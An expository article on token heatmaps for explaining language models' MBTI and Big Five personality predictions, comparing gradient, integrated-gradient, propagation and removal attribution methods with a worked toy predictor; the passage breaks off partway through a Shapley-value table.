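# Token heatmaps for explaining a language model's personality-type predictions

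## Personality types, text classifiers and token heatmaps

A token heatmap colours a text to show how much each token affected a language model's prediction. Tokens are the words and parts of words that the model takes as input. If the model is predicting the writer's personality, the heatmap is meant to show which words pushed the prediction towards introversion, for example.

Interest in token heatmaps comes partly from impatience with research that only measures accuracy. Researchers have spent years making programs more accurate at guessing personality from text. Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, object that this leaves open what drives the guesses, which could be signs of personality or some accident of the data. The worry is fair, because the labels in this field have odd origins. A predictor (the model whose personality prediction needs explaining)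 learns whatever helps it match its labels, so it helps to know where the labels came from before reading a heatmap.

### Types and traits

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) is a questionnaire that sorts people into sixteen types. It places each person on one side of each of four pairs of traits, and the four letters form the type. INTJ, for example, stands for introverted, intuitive, thinking and judging. The definitions below follow *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024). The last column lists the trait that correlates with each pair in a rival scheme, the Big Five, and comes from *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (Gjurković, 2025).

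| MBTI pair | What it concerns | Related Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (E) / Introversion (I) | Drawing energy from company or from solitude | Extraversion |
| Sensing (S) / Intuition (N) | Taking in information through the senses or through interpretation and meaning | Openness to experience |
| Thinking (T) / Feeling (F) | Deciding by logic or by values and regard for people | Agreeableness |
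| Judging (J) / Perceiving (P) | Organising life in advance or staying open to what comes | Conscientiousness |

The Big Five places each person on five scales instead of assigning a type. The scales are the four in the table plus neuroticism, which has no MBTI counterpart. *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality* (Mairesse, Walker and colleagues, 2007) describes the ends of the scales with adjectives. Extraversion runs from aloof, reserved and shy to sociable, assertive and playful, and neuroticism from calm and unemotional to insecure and anxious. The scales were originally derived from words like these. Psychologists reasoned that a language would have words for the differences between people that matter most in daily life. They asked people which words fitted them, then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that rise and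 fall together, and repeatedly found five groups.

Most psychologists prefer the Big Five to the MBTI. According to Gjurković, studies have found the MBTI less reliable and less valid than other personality tests, meaning that its results are less consistent and less accurately reflect what it is meant to measure. Much of the problem is that most people score near the middle of a personality scale, where the MBTI divides them into two categories. Two people who give almost the same answers can be put in opposite categories, while mildly and extremely introverted people are put in the same one.

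In *Predicting judging-perceiving of Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) in online social forum*, Choong and Varathan (2021) argue that defenders of the MBTI have answered the critics. They cite a survey of 296 Korean online shoppers in which MBTI preferences correlated with impulsive and compulsive buying and the Big Five did not. One survey of shoppers does little to weaken the argument about splitting each scale in the middle. But the MBTI is popular, and for text classification its popularity matters more than its psychometrics. A four-letter code is easy to remember and post, and so many people post theirs that researchers have far more text with MBTI labels than with Big Five scores.

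### The two standard datasets

Most heatmap work on personality uses one or both of two collections, and they could hardly be less alike.

The larger dataset is called Kaggle, after the data science website that hosts it. It comes from a 2017 crawl of Personality Café, a web forum where people discuss personality. According to Choong and Varathan, it contains the last 50 posts of each of 8,675 users, about 1,226 words per user on average, along with each user's four-letter type.

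The users declared their own types on the forum, and no researcher tested them. Gjurković notes that such declarations often rest on a free online quiz, or just on reading descriptions of the types. To check the labels, Li and colleagues took 286 samples from this set and two similar ones, removed noise and giveaways, and had three trained annotators judge each writer's type from the text. They judged the declared label wrong in about 29% of the Kaggle data. Because the annotators saw only the posts, a mismatch can mean that a user misjudged their own type, or that an introvert wrote like an extravert across fifty posts.

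The other collection, Essays, is older and more orderly. Between 1997 and 2004, the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King had psychology students write down whatever came into their minds for 20 minutes and then fill in a Big Five questionnaire. Mairesse and colleagues count 2,479 essays and 1.9 million words. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which uses 2,348 of the essays, describes the writers as mostly first-year undergraduates at two universities in Texas. The essays are still in use partly because myPersonality, a much larger Facebook collection with Big Five scores, closed to researchers in 2018.

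The questionnaire gives each student a number on each trait, but most classifiers need classes. *Workshop on Computational Personality Recognition* (Celli, Pianesi and colleagues, 2013) created them by splitting each trait at the median, so that half of the students count as high and half as low. This is convenient, but it brings back what critics dislike about the MBTI. A predictor trained on these classes outputs only "high" or "low", with no category for the middle, where most people are.

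The essays show only faint signs of their writers' personalities. Mairesse and colleagues quote students with extreme scores. Their extreme introvert worries about getting up on time and wants an internet connection, while their extreme extravert feels "born to do BIG things on this earth" and mentions a party. A reader who knows the labels can see the traits in the extracts, but could easily imagine the labels swapped. After comparing eight teams' attempts on Essays and a small Facebook sample, Celli and colleagues concluded that strong predictive signs of personality in text are either absent or very sparse.

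### Why accuracy misleads, and what AUC measures

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. It is a sensible measure on Essays because the median split makes the two classes equal, so guessing scores about 0.5. Saeteros and colleagues reached between 0.590 and 0.637 on the five traits, which is only modestly better than guessing.

On the Kaggle set accuracy flatters. Adding up the counts that Li and colleagues give, 7,478 of the 8,675 users declare themselves intuitive, so a program that ignores the text and always answers "N" is right 86% of the time. The table sets this kind of lazy guessing beside the results of Saeteros and colleagues, who trained BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for sorting texts, on each of the four pairs. (They scored fragments of users' posts and not whole users, so the comparison is approximate.)

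| Pair | Larger class | Accuracy of always guessing it | BERT's accuracy | BERT's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I/E | Introversion | 0.77 | 0.834 | 0.739 |
| N/S | Intuition | 0.86 | 0.888 | 0.735 |
| F/T | Feeling | 0.54 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| J/P | Perceiving | 0.60 | 0.757 | 0.743 |

The model's accuracy is highest for intuition versus sensing, but this is also the pair where it improves least on always guessing the more common type, by under three percentage points. Its AUC for this pair is the lowest of the four.

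AUC stands for "area under the curve". A classifier normally produces a graded score, which counts as "introvert" above a chosen threshold. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of introverts correctly identified against the share of extraverts wrongly labelled as introverts. More simply, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen introvert scores higher than a randomly chosen extravert, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, while giving everyone the same score yields 0.5, however unbalanced the classes are.

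On Essays, Saeteros and colleagues report almost identical accuracy and AUC for every trait (both are 0.620 for extraversion, for instance). This would be expected if they calculated the AUC from the model's final yes-or-no answers instead of its graded scores, since the AUC would then equal the average of the two classes' hit rates. Choong and Varathan's best model for judging against perceiving shows a more usual gap, with an accuracy of 0.817 and an AUC of 0.889. If Saeteros and colleagues did use the yes-or-no answers, the N/S row implies, on a rough calculation, that BERT recognised about 95% of the texts by intuitive writers and only about half of those by sensing writers.

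The program that always answers "N" is 86% accurate, but no word affects its output, so a correct heatmap of it would be blank.

### From a post to a probability

When a predictor built on BERT receives a user's post, a tokenizer first splits it into tokens. Common words stay whole, while a rare string such as "INTJ" may be split into two or three pieces. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of several hundred numbers learned in training. Words with similar meanings have embeddings near one another.

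The embeddings pass through a stack of transformer layers, twelve in the smaller version of BERT. In each layer, a mechanism called attention works out how relevant every token is to every other token and mixes information between them accordingly. A small network then processes each token's numbers separately. After a few layers, the numbers at the position of "party" also contain information about the words around it, so the model can treat "I love a party" and "I dread a party" differently. This mixing also makes predictions hard to explain, because by the last layer no position represents only its own word, and an explanation has to trace the prediction back through the layers to the input tokens.

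At the top, the predictor takes the final numbers at one position (for BERT, a special marker at the start of the text), multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the products. The sum is the logit, the raw score for a class. A predictor with a single logit z for Introversion turns it into a probability p with the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 1 gives 0.73, and −1 gives 0.27. Some predictors instead have one logit per class and convert them all together with a function called softmax. For two classes, this is equivalent to applying the same formula to the difference between the two logits.

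Explanations usually target the logit rather than the probability. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, uses logits by default because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes, so a word can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the score of another. Probabilities also change less with the logit when they are near 0 or 1. A word that raises the logit from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability, whereas one that raises it from 4 to 5 adds about one.

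BERT can process at most 512 tokens at a time, and the average Kaggle user's posts contain more than twice that many words. Many researchers cut off the excess. Saeteros and colleagues instead divided the texts into fragments of 256 words to keep all the text, so one person's posts yield several predictions and several heatmaps. They also trained a separate model for each pair of letters. Explaining why someone was classified as INTJ therefore takes four explanations, one for each letter, and the same word may push the prediction in different directions in each.

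BERT in this role is a fine-tuned classifier. It was first trained to fill in missing words in a large body of general text, then trained further on posts with known labels, which adjusted its internal weights to the task. The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose language model, without changing its weights, by giving it the posts and a question such as "Is the writer an introvert or an extravert?" The model generates its answer by predicting the next token, so the relevant logits are those for the possible first tokens of the answer, for example "intro" and "extra".

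A fine-tuned classifier learns the associations in one dataset, including accidental ones, so a strange word in its heatmap can often be traced to that dataset. A prompted model draws on associations from all its training text. Its input also includes the instruction and any worked examples, which can affect the answer as much as the posts do, but a heatmap of the posts alone would omit them. If the answer is several tokens long, each token is a separate prediction with its own scores, so the full explanation is a grid of input tokens against output tokens. Interpreto handles this by having the user choose one output token at a time.

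### Cues, latents and attribution scores

Researchers use the word "feature" for two things. In traditional text classification, a feature is something that a program measures in the text. Gjurković's examples include words, topics, punctuation, emojis and readability. Poché and colleagues also write about higher-level features that a method learns from activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. Separate names make the distinction clearer. A cue is a word, phrase or habit of style in the text that a predictor could use. A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that researchers train to re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. For example, the word "alone" is a cue, while a latent might become active at all of "alone", "by myself" and "nobody else home", or at something that has no simple name.

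An attribution score is a signed number that a method assigns to a token for its contribution to one prediction. A positive score means that the token made the class in question more likely, and a negative score means that it made the class less likely. To take an example from Saeteros and colleagues, if a predictor classes an essay as agreeable, a positive score for "forgive" means that the word made that prediction more likely. The same word may score differently in another essay. To make a heatmap, a program prints the text and shades each token by its score, typically with one colour for positive scores, another for negative scores, and a deeper shade for scores further from zero.

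There are many methods for computing the scores, and they give different results. The differences are much easier to follow on a predictor small enough to understand completely.

### A toy predictor

Take an invented post: "INTJ here, happiest alone, though I went to one party." And take a predictor that looks for just three words in it. Let a be 1 if "INTJ" is present and 0 if it is not, and let b and c do the same for "alone" and "party". The logit for Introversion is

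z = 2·min(1, a + b) − c

The first term is worth 2 if the post contains "INTJ" or "alone" or both. A second sign of introversion adds nothing to the first. "Party" takes away 1. With three words there are only eight possible cases:

| "INTJ" | "alone" | "party" | Logit | Probability of Introversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0.73 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 0.73 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 0.73 |
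| no | no | yes | −1 | 0.27 |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | 0.88 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 0.88 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 0.88 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 0.50 |

The full post, in the top row, scores 1, and the predictor leans towards Introversion.

If a heatmap of this post shaded "happiest alone" deeply for Introversion, shaded "party" against it, and left "INTJ" white, a psychologist might well find it convincing. The heatmap would have high plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. But it would have poor faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the predictor actually used, because the formula includes "INTJ" and not "happiest". Plausibility misleads people more easily. Poché and colleagues sketch the case of a developer whose emotion classifier keeps making mistakes although the highlighted words look reasonable. The cause is that the data sources number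 the emotions inconsistently, which the developer could not have discovered from the highlighted words. Anyone can check an explanation of the toy predictor against its formula. BERT has around a hundred million weights and no formula that a person can read, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the high-scoring words and seeing how the prediction changes.

The word "INTJ" is also an example of label leakage, which occurs when the text contains the answer the predictor is supposed to work out. Li and colleagues sort leakage into three kinds. Writers may name a type or one of its poles ("ENFP", "introverted"). They may use the theory's jargon, such as "Te" for extraverted thinking, from which an informed reader can infer the type. Or they may quote results from another scheme, such as their Big Five scores. Leakage is common on personality forums, and it inflates the results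 of predictors trained on them. A faithful heatmap would be a good way to catch it, because the type names should be highlighted.

The toy predictor shows how that can go wrong. Removing only "INTJ" from the post leaves the logit at 1, because "alone" is still there. Removing only "alone" also leaves it at 1. Someone who checked the words one at a time would conclude that neither mattered and that the leaked label was harmless. But removing both lowers the logit to −1, which reverses the prediction. "Party" lowers the logit by exactly 1, whatever else the post contains. "INTJ" and "alone" contribute 2 points as a pair, but a heatmap has to colour each word separately.

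## Gradient methods: saliency and integrated gradients

Gradient methods score every token at once by calculating how the logit would change if each token's embedding changed slightly. The calculation takes little compute because it uses backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks. A program runs the predictor forwards on the text, then works backwards from the logit through the layers to get a slope for every number in every embedding. This requires the predictor's weights, so it works on BERT or a downloadable language model but not on a model that a company offers only as an online service.

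### From many slopes to one score

Gradient methods start from the embeddings of words because a program can change the numbers in an embedding by one per cent, which it can't do to a word like "alone". *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Captum, a software library for explaining models, computes the gradients at the embeddings and combines them into one score per token.

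Call the numbers in the embedding of "alone" x₁ to x_d, and let z be the logit for Introversion. The gradient is a list of slopes, g₁ to g_d. Each slope gives the rate at which z changes as the matching number increases, if nothing else changes. A heatmap needs a single number for the token, and there are two common ways to get it:

norm = √(g₁² + … + g_d²)

input times gradient = x₁g₁ + … + x_d·g_d

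Researchers often call the first kind of score saliency. It measures how sensitive the logit is to the token and is never negative, so it cannot separate words that favour introversion from words that count against it. Input times gradient can be positive or negative. It estimates how much the logit would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

The gradient norm and input times gradient can disagree badly. Suppose a token's embedding has only two numbers, 0.5 and −2, with slopes of 0.4 and 0.1. The gradient norm is about 0.41, but input times gradient is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The token would be coloured on the first heatmap and white on the second.

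### Saturation

The toy predictor from the previous section shows how plain gradients can fail. Its formula was z = 2·min(1, a + b) − c, where a, b and c stand for "INTJ", "alone" and "party". Here each is treated as a one-number embedding that can take any value from 0 to 1, and all three equal 1 in the invented post.

Since a + b is 2, the cap of 1 applies, and lowering either a or b from 1 to 0.99 doesn't change the output. The slopes are therefore 0 for "INTJ" and "alone" and −1 for "party". Because every input is 1, input times gradient gives the same scores. The heatmap would colour only "party", the one word that counts against the prediction, and leave the leaked label, "INTJ", white.

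Researchers call this saturation. The predictor already has so much evidence that a little more or less makes no difference. *GrAInS* (2025), a paper on steering language models with attribution scores, lists saturation and instability as the known weaknesses of plain gradients. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, helps with instability but does little for saturation unless the noise is large. In the toy case, both slopes stay at zero unless the noise pushes a + b below 1.

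### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed a remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Integrated gradients measures the slopes all the way from an uninformative baseline input to the real one, and so includes the stretch where the evidence still made a difference. Let x′ be the baseline and x the real input. The method moves along the straight line between them:

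x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1

The score for input number i is the distance it travels multiplied by its average slope on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂x_i dα, with the slope taken at x(α)

A token's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding.

These scores have a property called completeness, which follows from how the path works. When α increases by a tiny amount dα, each input moves by (x_i − x′_i)dα and changes the logit by its slope times that movement. Adding these changes over all the inputs gives the total change in the logit for that step. Adding up the steps gives the total change for the whole path:

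sum of all scores = z(x) − z(x′)

In the toy case, the baseline has none of the three words, so a = b = c = 0 and the logit is 0. Along the path to the full post, a and b both equal α, so a + b = 2α. The cap takes effect when α reaches one half, so the slope for "INTJ" is 2 before that point and 0 after it. The average slope is 1 and the distance is 1, so "INTJ" scores 1, and "alone" scores 1 by the same reasoning. "Party" has a slope of −1 throughout and scores −1. The total is 1, which equals the difference between the post's logit of 1 and the baseline's logit of 0.

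No one can solve the integral exactly for a real predictor, so programs average the slopes at several points along the line. With five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slopes for "INTJ" are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.8. The three scores then add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Users can check for this shortfall and use more points if they find it.

Completeness guarantees only the total of the scores, not how that total is divided among the words. If the path switched on "INTJ" completely before starting on "alone", "INTJ" would score 2 and "alone" 0, and the total would still be right. The even split comes from the straight-line path, which brings in both words at the same rate. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) discusses other desirable properties, such as a score of zero for any input that has no effect on the output. Integrated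 gradients has this property, so it would produce the correct blank heatmap for the program that always answers "N".

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. Each method's total score is higher when removing its highest-scoring tokens greatly weakens the prediction and keeping only those tokens preserves it.

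| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Classifying film reviews as positive or negative is the task closest to personality prediction, because the evidence is spread over many words. On this task, the plain gradient did worse than random scores, and input times gradient barely beat them. Integrated gradients did much better but fell well short of the new method in the last row, which passes the direction of the target answer backwards through a simplified copy of the network.

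### What counts as an empty text

Integrated gradients explains a difference from the baseline, so a different baseline gives a different map. For images the usual baseline is a black picture, but text has no obvious equivalent. The 2017 paper suggests an embedding of all zeros. Other options are the mask token, which marks a hidden word during BERT's training; the padding token, which fills short texts to a standard length; the unknown token, which replaces characters the tokenizer cannot represent; and the average of all the embeddings.

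Using the average as the baseline can hide a leaked label. In the toy case, suppose each of the three words is half present in the baseline, so that a = b = c = 0.5. The baseline logit is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and a + b never falls below 1 on the way to the full post. The leaked label, "INTJ", therefore scores 0 again, as does "alone", and "party" scores −0.5. These scores still correctly add up to the change in the logit from 1.5 to 1.

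An unbalanced dataset such as the Kaggle set creates a different problem. Suppose a predictor rates an empty text 86% likely to be by an intuitive writer, which is the share of such users in the set. The baseline logit is then already about 1.8. For a post rated 90% likely, the logit is about 2.2, so the scores add up to only about 0.4. The heatmap covers only the rise from 86% to 90%, and if a program stretches the colours to fill the available range, the reader will not notice how small that rise is.

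*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant comparison of baselines. The study used BERTAgent, a model that scores texts for agency, meaning how far the language expresses goals and the ability to achieve them. Agency is a fair stand-in for a personality trait because it is a psychological quality that a BERT-like model infers from wording. The texts were 1,600 tweets about Covid-19, 1,500 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences from women's accounts of verbal aggression, and 300 very short tweets.

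The researchers tested four baselines, excluding the unknown token, and kept the markers at the start and end of the text unchanged in each. They measured how much the output changed when they deleted the highest-scoring words, and again when they kept only those words. The share of words ranged from 10% to 85%, according to Aghababaei's master's thesis, which has the same title as the paper. They also measured the model's output for the baseline itself, which they wanted near zero, and the approximation error, which is the shortfall from completeness as a share of the true total.

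| Baseline | Deletion measures | Output for the baseline | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Among the best | Nearest zero at almost all lengths | Slightly above mask |
| Mask | Worst | Steady, but further from zero | Lowest |
| Padding | Among the best | High for long texts | High |
| Average | Among the best | Highest for long texts | Highest |

The researchers settled on the zero baseline with 300 steps. Beyond 50 steps the ranking of the words hardly changed, but the approximation error kept falling until about 300. The baselines differed only slightly on the deletion measures, though the differences were statistically significant, so the result is not a strong reason to avoid the mask token as a baseline. The result also depends partly on the researchers' requirement that the baseline give an output near zero, which is sensible for a model whose scale has a neutral point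 at zero, but less so for a classifier trained on an unbalanced dataset.

Three psychologists then judged the highlighted words in 178 texts. The highlights mostly fell on language that expressed agency, but about 20% of the texts had false alarms. The maps got worse as the texts got longer and the agency score got weaker, which is a problem for personality prediction, where texts are long and the signs are faint. The psychologists' ratings also measure only how plausible the highlights are, since they didn't test whether the model relied on those words.

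*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead uses the mask token. It argues that masks appeared constantly in its model's training, so the model learned to treat them as missing information. Most chatbots are autoregressive models, which are trained to predict the next token, without masks. The paper argues that zeros and padding are just strange inputs to these models. When *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) used zeros, the scores were concentrated on the first few tokens and faded roughly exponentially through the text. This happened because of the attention sink, a tendency for attention in these models to concentrate on the opening tokens whatever they are. The paper concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models. *GrAInS* found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested on such models. The two findings are compatible,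 since Jantsch and colleagues also found integrated gradients better than other gradient methods but still far from the best method overall.

With a prompted predictor, one must also choose which part of the prompt to blank out in the baseline. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and pictures, keeps the prompt template and replaces only the user's text with padding. This would suit personality prompts well. If the baseline keeps the question "Is the writer an introvert or an extravert?" and blanks out only the posts, the question gets a score of zero, and the scores of the posts add up to the difference they made to the answer.

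### Straight lines between words

Integrated gradients takes nearly all its measurements at points that don't correspond to any word, such as the point halfway between the mask embedding and the embedding of "alone". The predictor wasn't trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real text.

Discretized integrated gradients, which Sanyal and Ren proposed in 2021, replaces the straight line with a bent one that passes close to the embeddings of real words. The scores still add up to the change in the output, but searching for suitable words for each path is slow. Aghababaei and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because earlier tests had found no consistent improvement on RoBERTa, the BERT-like model underlying BERTAgent.

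Another variant, sequential integrated gradients, blanks out one word at a time, so the model still sees real words everywhere else. In the toy case, when "INTJ" goes from 0 to 1 with "alone" already present, a + b goes from 1 to 2 and the cap applies throughout, so "INTJ" scores 0. "Alone" scores 0 for the same reason. The method therefore has the problem that integrated gradients was meant to solve, and it also loses completeness. On the short tweets it took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Aghababaei and colleagues found it better on only one deletion measure, and only for texts of up to ten tokens, though the thesis rates it more highly.

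### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT runs the predictor once on the baseline and once on the real input, without following a path between them, and compares the two runs at every step of the calculation. It replaces the gradient, which is the slope at a single point, with the slope of the line joining the two results. In the toy predictor, a + b goes from 0 to 2 while min(1, a + b) goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is one half. Multiplying by the 2 in the formula gives 1. "INTJ" and "alone" each changed by 1, so each scores 1, and "party" scores −1. These scores match those from integrated gradients but take far less computation.

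DeepLIFT works less well on transformers. Aghababaei and colleagues found that it took about a tenth of the time of integrated gradients but did worse on the deletion measures in all four datasets. A likely reason is that attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the text. If an attention weight goes from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies goes from 1 to 3, the product rises by 1.6, and DeepLIFT needs a rule for dividing that increase between the two.

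*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the change in a product by multiplying each quantity's change by the average of the other quantity. If the weight changes by 0.4 and the value averages 2, the weight contributes 0.8. If the value changes by 2 and the weight averages 0.4, the value also contributes 0.8, for a total of 1.6. With similar rules for the other operations, the token scores add up exactly to the change in the output. In a deletion test against six other methods, DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with the model Qwen3-8B. The test probably favors DeltaTrace, because it blanks out tokens with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses for its baseline.

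Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses no baseline. It distributes the logit backwards, layer by layer, crediting each unit in proportion to its contribution. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the guiding principle as conservation, meaning that the credit in every layer adds up to the logit. In the toy predictor, the logit of 1 splits into 2 from the capped term and −1 from "party". The 2 passes unchanged through the cap and divides equally between "INTJ" and "alone", because each contributed 1 to the sum. The scores for "INTJ", "alone" and "party" are again 1, 1 and −1.

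LRP also needs special rules for attention, and the best-known set is AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows that AttnLRP can be computed in a single backward pass as input times gradient, with the gradients altered at the difficult operations. However, AttnLRP gives up strict conservation, so its scores need not add up to the logit. Older versions of LRP needed new code for each type of model, but *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines the rules for basic operations instead, and its program could handle 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 different models.

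According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same outputs, if their internal calculations differ. Integrated gradients avoids this theoretical weakness because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole. The weakness may not matter to someone using the heatmap to learn how one particular network reached its answer.

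### Which logit to explain in a prompted model

If a fine-tuned predictor has a single logit for Introversion, that logit is the only target whose gradient can be taken. A prompted model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the obvious choice is the logit of the answer it gave. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses this target for models from the LLaMA and Qwen families. But the resulting map mixes the reasons the model chose that answer with the reasons it gave an answer of that kind at all. For example, the map would highlight an instruction such as "reply with I or E" because it raises both logits, even though it favours neither answer.

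The difference between the two logits is a better target. Suppose "party" raises the logit for "I" by 0.5 and the logit for "E" by 1.5. A heatmap of the "I" logit would show "party" as evidence for introversion. A heatmap of "I" minus "E" gives it −1, which is right. The difference also has a clear meaning, since it equals the logarithm of the odds between the two answers:

z_I − z_E = ln(p_I / p_E)

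The difference between the two answers' logits is the same quantity as the single logit of a two-class predictor, so heatmaps of prompted and fine-tuned models can be compared. For integrated gradients, a program can make one map for each answer and subtract one from the other.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of target with AttnLRP to study mistakes by small language models. They explained the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of the right one, with red for tokens that favoured the mistake and blue for those against it. In one example, the smallest model wrote a comma although the prompt banned them. The word "commas" had no negative score in that model's heatmap but a clearly negative one in a larger model's. For three of the four benchmarks, they could identify the source of the error from the heatmaps alone in most of the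 cases they analysed. Many mistakes in mathematics remained unexplained.

Two of their precautions would also apply to personality predictions. They excluded special tokens when setting the colour scale, because the attention sink gives those tokens huge scores that would hide the differences among the others. They also analysed only cases where the logits differed by more than 1 (odds of about 2.7 to 1), since differences in numerical precision alone can shift logits by up to about 0.5. By that standard, a model that favours "I" over "E" by 0.3 has too weak a preference to explain.

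The letter "I" is also a pronoun, so a model about to write "I think the writer is an extravert" would have a high logit for "I". It is safer to ask for whole words and compare the first tokens of "introvert" and "extravert".

When a model reasons before answering, its answer may depend mostly on what it has already written. If the reasoning says that the writer prefers solitude, for example, blanking out the posts but leaving that sentence in place could have little effect on the answer. Liang and colleagues therefore explain the reasoning and the answer together, by adding up the log-probabilities of all their tokens. This captures the posts' influence on the reasoning, but some of the scores will then reflect the model's choice of wording rather than the personality type.

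### HETA

Most of the methods above rely on slopes of one sort or another. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add two other kinds of information. Their score for a token is

score = M × (0.5·S + 0.5·I)

M measures how much attention flows from the token to the position of the prediction, through all the layers. S measures curvature, which is how quickly the slopes change as the token's embedding changes. Curvature can reveal a token whose slope is zero at one point but not nearby. I measures how far the model's predicted probabilities shift when the token is masked.

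The reported gains are large. On a test that disturbs tokens according to their scores, using GPT-J and passages containing distracting sentences, HETA scored 10.3, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients and 2.05 for the best of the other methods. The researchers also used texts that join a story to a science passage to measure how much of the score fell on the passage containing the answer, and reported values between 4.25 and 5.10. These values are harder to accept because the scores add up to 1 by the researchers' own definition, so this measure cannot exceed 1.

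HETA has a more basic drawback for personality heatmaps because its scores are never negative. "Party", which counts against introversion, would have the same colour as a word that counts for it. Curvature also doesn't help with the toy post. The predictor is flat beyond the cap, so both the slope and the curvature are zero for "INTJ" and "alone". Masking just one of the two words also changes nothing, so HETA would give both a score of zero, and the heatmap would again fail to show the leaked label.

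## Removal methods: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Removal methods change the text itself and run the predictor again. The simplest is occlusion, which researchers also call leave-one-out. A program deletes one token, or puts a mask token in its place, and records how far the logit falls:

occlusion score = z(full text) − z(text without the token)

Occlusion runs the predictor n + 1 times on a text of n tokens, once on the full text and once with each token removed. It needs no gradients, so it also works on a model whose weights are secret.

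*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) describes an influential early removal method for text, which erases words from film reviews and measures how much less likely the correct label becomes. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. An example is "revelatory" in a negative review that called a film flat apart from one revelatory performance. Negative scores can help trace a model's mistakes.

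On the toy post, occlusion fails in the same way as plain gradients, with scores of 0 for "INTJ", 0 for "alone" and −1 for "party". Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that word alone. But the scores add up to −1, while the three words together raise the logit from 0 to 1.

### Redundant cues

"INTJ" and "alone" are redundant, meaning that either has the same effect as both. Such redundancy is common on personality forums. If a user writes "INTJ" ten times and one mention is enough to add the full 2 points to the logit, deleting any one mention leaves nine, so all ten score 0. Occlusion therefore reveals less about the type name when users repeat it more often. A real predictor would probably react a little to each mention, but the scores would still be far too small for such a decisive cue.

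Redundancy also makes a word's score depend on what else is in the text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a question, recalculating the occlusion scores each time. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing one supposedly unimportant word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important.

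One response is to remove words in groups. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained a program to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. For the toy post, this set is "INTJ" and "alone", which is what a reader would want to know. But the set doesn't show how much each word matters, and it leaves out "party".

### Shapley values

A way to give each word a graded score comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing winnings among players. Start with an empty text and add the words one at a time, noting how much each one raises the logit when it arrives. Then average over every possible order of arrival. In symbols, the score of word i in a text of n words is

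φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ z(S with i) − z(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other words and |S| is the number of words in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before word i. For "INTJ" in the toy post the calculation is short:

| Words already present | Share of orders | Rise in the logit from adding "INTJ" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 2 |
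| "alone" | 1/6 | 0 |
| "party" | 1/6 | 2 |
| "alone" and "party" | 1/3 | 0 |

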